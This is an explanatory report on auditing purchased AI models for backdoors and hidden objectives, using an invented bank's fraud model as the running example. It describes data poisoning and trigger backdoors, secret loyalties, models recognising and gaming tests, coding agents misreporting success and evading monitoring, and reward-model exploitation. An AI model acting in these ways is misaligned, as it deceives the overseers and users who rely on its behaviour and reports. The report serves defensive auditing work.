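# Can a Regulated Industry Verify That a Deployed AI Model Was Not Trained with Malicious Intent?

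## What a buyer would have to verify

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often do not train it themselves. A bank that screens payments, a hospital that reads scans or a company that runs a power grid may buy a model from a supplier, which may have started from another company's model. Auditors and the public authorities that regulate banking, medical devices and infrastructure must verify such a model from outside the companies that made it. They need to find out what the model does, how it came to do it, and whether anyone meant it to do harm.

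A bank might buy a model to screen payments for fraud from a vendor that downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further on past payments, some honest and some fraudulent. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The bank sends the model a description of each new payment and gets back a risk score. Payments with low scores go through, and a human investigator looks at the rest.

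The bank is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that a congressional investigation found Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, building on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with a second committee, was arguing against reliance on Chinese suppliers, but what it describes can happen with an open-weight model from any country. A company can download the model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from.

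### How companies make and resell a model

At the start of training, a model's weights are random. The developer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. After a vast number of repetitions the model predicts well, which requires it to have learned grammar, facts and much else. This stage, called pre-training, takes more text than anyone could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers therefore collect text from all over the internet, including pages that strangers can edit.

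The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. This data might be example answers that people have written, or people's ratings of the model's own answers. The developer then either publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access to the model as an online service. Another company can fine-tune the model again, as the bank's vendor did, and build its own software around it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications with it. It is possible that none of them has seen the whole process.

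A buyer of conventional software can, at least in principle, have someone read the code. That helps much less here. The program that runs a model mostly multiplies and adds, and an honest fraud model and a corrupted one can run on the same program, line for line. What differs is the weights: billions of numbers, of which no single one means "approve this payment". Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on defending models against tampering, draw the contrast with software in which developers write explicit instructions. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, whereas poisoned training examples dissolve into the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious mark. (Data poisoning is the placing of material in training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour.)

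The bank also cannot simply repeat the training and compare the results. Apart from the cost, the same code and data can yield different weights on a second run, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) pointed out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Even a developer that publishes everything has therefore not proved that the published code and data produced the model's weights.

### Three claims that come apart

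A vendor who calls a model trustworthy may be making three claims at once.

- **The model contains no backdoor or hidden objective.** A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, occurs. A hidden objective is an aim that the model pursues without its users' knowledge and does not disclose. This claim concerns a property of the weights, and it is true or false whatever anyone intended.
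- **The vendor trained the model as it says.** This is a claim about history. The evidence for it is the training provenance: the record of what data, code, people and steps produced the model.
- **Nobody meant harm.** This is a claim about people's states of mind, and the weights do not have one to inspect.

A developer can give an incomplete account of a model's training without malicious intent. In March 2026 Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, as its own, without disclosing that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a Cursor employee, Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of the pre-training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the omission came to light only after Kimi employees dug into the model. A Cursor co-founder called it "a miss". Moonshot confirmed an authorised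 commercial partnership, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Neither article alleges a backdoor or any wish to hurt customers. Aguirre and Millet had expected lapses of this general sort, because competition and the improvised nature of the work give developers reasons to under-report what went into a model even when they are not malicious.

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit the planted text to bypass the model's safety restrictions, according to Banerjee and Aarne. If DeepSeek had declared that it trained on public code, the declaration would have been true, but the model would still have contained the backdoor. Nothing in their account suggests that DeepSeek wanted the backdoor. Whether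 Pliny meant to cause harm or to demonstrate a weakness is a separate question.

Someone can also act maliciously without harming the deployed model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company called the interference malicious but said that it affected only a research project, not commercial projects or ByteDance's large models. Both the allegation and the account of the damage rest on ByteDance's word. If both are true, someone intended harm but did not harm the models that customers used. An outsider who plants poisoned text on the web may also fail to harm a model.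 Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect.

The hardest case for an auditor is a model that has a hidden behaviour even though its training history is accurate and shows nothing visibly wrong. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites experiments in which models acquired traits from data that seemed innocuous, and others in which backdoors emerged from individually benign training examples. The bank's vendor could hand over a complete and accurate list of its data, and an auditor could read every item without finding the problem.

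The property matters most to the bank's customers, because an undetected fraudulent payment costs the same no matter who planned it. Intent matters for blame and punishment, where the law has its own definitions, and for deciding whether the bank should buy from this vendor again. The history matters mainly as evidence about the property and the intent.

### Kinds of corruption

Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve somebody else. If a bank's fraud model were sabotaged, it would miss more fraud of all kinds. The bank would have a fair chance of noticing, since its losses would rise and the model would do badly on test cases with known answers.

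Systematic bias is the crudest of several forms of subversion. Banerjee and Aarne have political slant in mind, but a fraud model might also score every payment to one country as riskier than it is. Because the bias is always present, repeated testing tends to reveal it, although people may then disagree about what a neutral score would have been. Lopsided records of past fraud could produce the same bias without an attacker.

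A model with a backdoor behaves properly except on payments that carry the trigger, such as a certain phrase in the reference field. A tester who never tries that phrase will see only proper behaviour. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours a particular person, company or state. For example, the fraud model might be lenient with payments that benefit one firm, in ways that nobody specified in advance.

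Researchers define secret loyalties differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that scheme on someone's behalf across many situations without a trigger, and they judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for it. Lamerton and Roger describe a spectrum. At one end is the backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed result. Further along is what they call a narrow secret loyalty, which favours a specific beneficiary but only under restricted conditions. As examples, they built models that encouraged users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician. The broader definition suits the bank better, because a model that only returns a risk score can favour someone even though it has little room to scheme.

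### Who could be responsible

Several parties had a chance to corrupt the bank's model, and they stand at different points in the chain.

| Who | What they could do | Does the vendor mean harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Fine-tune a backdoor into the model, or show auditors one model and deploy another | Yes |
| An insider at the vendor | Tamper with the fine-tuning data, or replace the finished weights | No, unless the insider runs the company |
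| The upstream developer, or an insider there | Publish an open-weight model that already has a backdoor | No |
| An outsider | Plant text on public sites that the upstream developer later collects | No |

A bank satisfied of the vendor's good faith would have addressed only one of these possibilities. Even an honest vendor's fine-tuning does not reliably remove earlier tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived a later user's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

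The attack is easiest for the outsider, who needs no access to any company and, as later experiments showed, only a few hundred documents. Insiders are more likely to succeed. Most data for the later stages of training is private, so an attacker generally needs to be inside the company to reach it, and insiders can study the filters and write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. When the attacker is an executive, there is little difference between a rogue employee and a malicious supplier.

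They rank states as the most likely attackers, and a state may act through more than one row of the table, for instance by recruiting an insider or poisoning public data. They also list an AI system with goals its developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of its successor, so the resulting model could be dangerous even if no human meant harm.

Banerjee and Aarne's judgement about ordinary criminals may not apply to the bank. They discount financially motivated groups because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. But they were writing about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, where an attacker would have to profit indirectly from a slight bias, for example by trading ahead of it. A thief who knew the trigger in a fraud-screening model could profit much more directly, by getting fraudulent payments past it.

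### What an auditor can get to see

How far anyone can test the three claims depends on access, which comes at four levels.

With **query access**, usually called black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For the bank, this means submitting test payments and looking at the scores.

An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and its internal activity, which is the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see what behavior emerges.

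**Training records** include the data, the code, the logs and the results of the supplier's own tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) calls access to these records "outside-the-box" because it concerns how the model was developed and how people use it.

**The supplier's staff and premises.** Auditors interview the engineers and see for themselves how the company controls its data and machines.

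Usage varies here too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)

One discussion of access and evidence in auditing counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, though typically not the training data. It argues that auditors should accept nothing less than the ability to query the system, and that each stronger form of access brings them closer to being able to rebuild it from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state which access they had, because the same verdict means different things at different levels of access.

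Audits with more access also take longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an auditor's evidence justifies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying several versions of a model and receive a limited amount of non-public information. A more extensive audit takes months or longer and adds deeper access to the system, many internal documents, and interviews with staff across several functions.

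The bank cannot simply move from one level to the next, because each company in the chain controls access to different evidence. Anyone can inspect the weights of the original open-weight model without permission. The developer holds the pre-training records, but it has no contract with the bank and may be in another country. The bank can inspect the vendor's fine-tuned weights only if the vendor agrees to hand them over. If the vendor hosts the model, users also cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one the auditor examined, a difficulty that Aguirre and Millet raised. The vendor's engineers, even if candid in an interview, can vouch only for the training they did themselves.

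## What a passed behavioural test shows

The bank's cheapest check needs only query access. The bank runs the fraud model on past payments that it knows were fraudulent or legitimate, then compares the scores with the known answers. Any real fraud model makes some honest mistakes, so the bank has to define a failure narrowly, for example as a very low score for an obvious fraud. If the bank tests 10,000 payments picked at random and finds no failures, the model's failure rate could still be above zero, but the bank can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

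### The rule of three

Assume that the model fails each test with the same probability, p, and that the tests are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is therefore the one for which

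(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 tests with no failures is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a bank that handles ten million payments a year would see 3,000 bad decisions annually.

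| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad decisions this allows in ten million payments |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bank needs ten times as many tests to cut the bound to a tenth. Engineers in other fields know this problem well. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

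The arithmetic holds only if the test payments are varied and the vendor does not know them in advance. Ten thousand near-copies of one payment provide little more evidence than a single test, because the model will probably treat them all alike. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass its test, in which case a clean result is much weaker evidence.

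The rule of three also assumes that every failure is noticed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT's output. If they had been checking for a single kind of failure and could detect every instance, finding none would have given an upper bound of about 0.0004% on its rate. They assumed instead that their auditing procedure would reliably catch a new misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the smallest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher.

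### Why the bound fails against an adversary

The rule of three applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the bank samples last year's payments, the bound holds for next year's to the extent that they resemble last year's. For ordinary errors, it is often reasonable to assume this resemblance.

The assumption that payments in use will resemble those in the test is not reasonable for a backdoor. A thief who plants one will choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to contain, such as an odd phrase in the reference field that no customer has ever typed. The thief also decides how often the phrase appears after the model goes into use. It might appear in none of next year's ten million payments, or in 5,000 of them in one afternoon, and the model could approve all 5,000. The bank's figure of 3,000 bad decisions is not an upper limit, because a failure rate depends on the inputs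 as well as the model, and the thief controls some of the inputs.

The bank could try to guess the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible combinations. Ten million random tries would have about a one in 100 million chance of finding the trigger. At a thousand tests a second, those tries would take less than three hours, but testing every combination would take about 32,000 years.

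These odds are for blind guessing. They improve if similar phrases also activate the backdoor, or if the trigger is made up of ordinary words and the tester tries likely phrases first. They get worse if the trigger is longer, or if the backdoor needs several conditions at once, a possibility Banerjee and Aarne raise. The bank would also have to put each guess into a payment that the model normally flags, since a legitimate payment gets a low score with or without the trigger.

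### Models that recognise a test

A tester also assumes that the model behaves during the test as it will in use. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness".

A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone planting that ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about how it was being assessed after training meant only to improve its capabilities. A model's ability to recognise tests therefore does not by itself show that someone corrupted it.

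Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), and the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, and a model might not make the distinction unprompted.

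Some common tests are much easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT use. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

The problem extends to the open-weight models that a vendor might build on. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a study by the company Neo Research, which found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The study included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K2.6 is a later version of the model that Cursor used without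 disclosing it.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but the absence of such signs is weak evidence that it does not. In the system card (safety report) released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers with white-box access can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity could be used to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied.

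### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, so the bank also needs to know whether recognition changes its behaviour. The evidence on this is mixed.

There is worrying evidence that models can recognise a test and act on that knowledge. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-research test worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools (which read a model's internal activity) review transcripts of behavioural audits, and had a judge model score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,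 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment on a closely related model did measure the direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

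Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something different in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. If this holds more widely, testers have to consider what a model takes the test to be measuring, and disguising the test may not be enough.

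A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced this difficulty after models took unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. It noted in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) that when a model correctly states that its surroundings are simulated and then misbehaves, it is harder to judge whether the model would do the same in real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict because the model seemed to recognise the test. The same paper cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

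For the bank, the risk that a model detects a test depends on the product. A model that reads one payment record and returns a number has few clues that it is being tested, provided the test records look real. An AI agent that investigates suspicious accounts over many steps processes far more information about its surroundings, and a tester has to fake all of it convincingly.

### Making tests more like real use

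One approach is to make the test more like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, a real coding assistant, sends to its developer, and copied its tools and the way it manages information. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in this setting, models could barely distinguish the results from records of AISI's own work with Claude Code. The best model identified the test correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

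The imitation worked less well for the sabotage tests, which mattered most. Models could still distinguish these scenarios from real work, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warned that they could have missed a model that would sabotage work only in response to a trigger they did not try.

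Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations so that their tests relied less on imitating real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real use.

The replays also helped to predict how models would behave after release. The team looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Using the replays, it had correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven using a standard set of difficult prompts. Individual estimates could still be far off. For one misbehaviour, the estimate from the replays was 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. The team attributed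 most of its largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one.

Outsiders can also use the method, but less precisely. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

The bank is better placed than most outsiders because it already holds the relevant data. It can replay its own past payments, and it can run the new model on live payments alongside its existing system, recording the new scores without acting on them. The live payments are real, so their content cannot reveal that a test is under way.

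More realistic tests are harder for the model to recognise, but they do not help the bank find a trigger. Even a perfect replay of last year's payments would not contain a trigger phrase that nobody used that year. Tests can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

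### Where behavioural tests work well

Behavioural tests are much better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 2% of cases, the chance that 300 independent tests will all miss it is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. General sabotage and systematic bias cause frequent faults, so they are poor choices for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Misbehaviour at that rate does occur in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents without looking inside the models. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some, for example, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

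Tests can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. They treat the finding as limited evidence because it involves only one, fairly common misbehaviour.

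Behavioural tests need only query access, so the bank can run them without the upstream developer's cooperation and repeat them whenever the vendor updates the model.

Tests are much more powerful when the auditor has a specific suspicion. Without one, an auditor may miss a hidden objective, as happened in black-box audits of the narrow secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built. If the bank suspects that its model favours one firm, it can prepare pairs of suspicious payments that differ only in the recipient's name and check whether payments to that firm consistently get lower scores. If the favouritism might apply only to large sums or certain countries, the bank can also vary the amount and country.

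A suspected trigger is even easier to check. If investigators find an odd phrase in a thief's messages, the bank can add it to 20 fraudulent payments of a kind the model normally flags nine times out of ten. If the phrase has no effect and the results are independent, the chance that the model misses all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or effectively zero. If the model still flags the payments at its usual rate, the bank has good evidence that the phrase alone is not a trigger for payments of that kind.

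## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

An auditor of a newly received model usually has no particular phrase or beneficiary to test, and must first work out what to look for. Researchers use blind audits to measure how well auditors do this. One team trains a model, called a model organism, to have a known unwanted behaviour. Other people, or AI systems, then investigate the model without being told what the behaviour is. The first team can mark their answers right or wrong, which nobody can do for a supplier's real model.

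### The first auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with a specially trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that the model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human judges and score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and his colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and the trained model exploited them. For instance, it would add chocolate to a savoury dish and explain vaguely that this gave depth of flavour.

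Each team first investigated freely, then received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that shared it. The three teams that could look at a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The data mattered because a small part of it described the invented errors. A team that found those documents could read the full list of errors, or ask the model what it had learned about reward models. The best team needed only one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Text about an AI model with worrying behaviour activated a feature linked to the documents about reward models.

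Anthropic later searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same text and found those documents just as well, so looking inside the model had added nothing in that case. It did help explain why the model added chocolate. A search for training text similar to an omelette recipe returned only more recipes, whereas the autoencoder showed features for reward model errors alongside those for cooking. Switching these features on and off established that they caused the behavior.

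Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a study of four teams and one model, partly because real training data may contain no small set of documents that explains what is wrong. Without the upstream developer's data, the bank's auditors would start in much the same position as the team that failed.

### An AI investigator and 56 models

Games with human auditors are slow, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate, all built from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, each trained into the model in four different ways.

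Flattery, one of the 14 behaviours, shows up in almost any conversation. Others appear only with particular subjects or users. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. None of the behaviours depends on a secret phrase, which the investigator would have been unlikely to guess. Additional training made all the models less likely to reveal their behaviour when asked.

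The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

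Several of the extra tools are black-box techniques that take a model out of its usual role of answering a user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes what the user would say next, which can reveal information that training had suppressed in its answers. In text completion, the model continues a plain passage of text outside any conversation.

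These techniques helped the investigator a great deal when a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results, but not at all when the investigator had to operate them itself.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
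| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a tool that runs preset test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering, a white-box tool, adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. The auditor then compares the answers with and without the push. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts the model's activity partway through its calculation into the words it would produce at that point. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a model trained to describe internal activity in ordinary language. Every white-box tool did worse overall than the three black-box techniques used in batches.

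The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against disclosing it. On these models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and text completion in batches reached 86.6%.

The 14 hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. The investigator's success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across the tools. It did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

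Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of these models a model with a real hidden objective would most resemble. The bank's vendor trained its model on examples of payments, not on documents describing how the model should behave, so the models that are harder to audit may be the better guide to the bank's case.

### Why useful tools often failed to help

The investigator made poor use of some tools that could produce good evidence. It did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned little more than it would have from chat.

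Other tools distracted the investigator. Petri's standard scenarios focus on high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with models that agree with users who are wrong: the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37.

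Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its effort on these false leads. The steering method may be the cause. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that honesty steering doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours were discovered on AuditBench. Its methods intervene only where the model's internal activity falls on the dishonest side of a boundary, while Sheshadri and colleagues steered everywhere.

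The investigator also had trouble inferring behaviours from the evidence. One behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the program. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

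A hint worked better when it pointed to a subject the investigator could ask about directly. With chat alone, the investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with the autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may need less help to use such tools well.

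### Training a model to describe itself

An auditor could also try to make the model report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned several hundred models from the same base, planting a chosen behaviour in each. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights. When they added it to any of these models and asked about unusual behaviour, the model tended to describe its planted behaviour.

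The adapter also worked on models that were not used to train it. An investigator using it succeeded in 59% of runs on the Llama versions of AuditBench's 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion in batches, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

The adapter was less effective at explaining behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a copy of Anthropic's score-seeking model that other researchers had built on Llama. The model described 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, the model never stated the objective that connected them, so an auditor would not have learned the reason for the behaviours.

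This approach is attractive for the bank because so many companies fine-tune the same few open-weight models that one adapter for each popular base model could be used on many vendors' products. However, the adapter is better at detecting what fine-tuning has added than what was already in the base model. In a test of two behaviours, 22% and 26% of the model's self-reports named the behaviour when researchers had added it by later fine-tuning, compared with 8% and 10% when it was already in the base model. The adapter would therefore be less likely to detect a behaviour planted by the base model's developer than one planted by the bank's own vendor.

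*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the training of such adapters by blending the weights of fine-tuned models to create extra examples. The study used smaller versions of the AuditBench models, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The share of self-reports that named the planted behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. These percentages cannot be compared with the 59%, because an investigator who reads many self-reports and makes ten guesses can succeed even if most of the reports are wrong. Boëlle and colleagues expect adapters to work less well on models whose fine-tuning differed greatly from that of the training examples.

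An auditor who has both the vendor's model and its base can compare the two directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports substantial gains on AuditBench from isolating the largest change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The gains were for models trained on documents, with almost no improvement for those trained on example conversations. The bank could make this comparison only if its vendor had disclosed the base model, which Cursor at first did not do.

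A newer white-box tool might reduce auditors' need for training data, access to which determined the outcome of the 2025 game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One turns a piece of a language model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description captured much of the information in the activity. On one deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data.

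Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its output did not mention this. But the tool's training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

### Loyalties with narrow conditions

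AuditBench's investigator could often find a behaviour by raising the right subject. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built were much harder to find, because the models favoured a particular politician only with users who already held certain extreme views. In conversations that met the conditions, the three main models encouraged extreme acts about 70% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew, from almost nothing to everything. They used five static black-box methods, in which the auditor uses prompts written in advance and does not adapt to the answers. The methods included direct questions, prefilling and user sampling.

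| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate of the static methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician whom the model favours | 0% to 17% |
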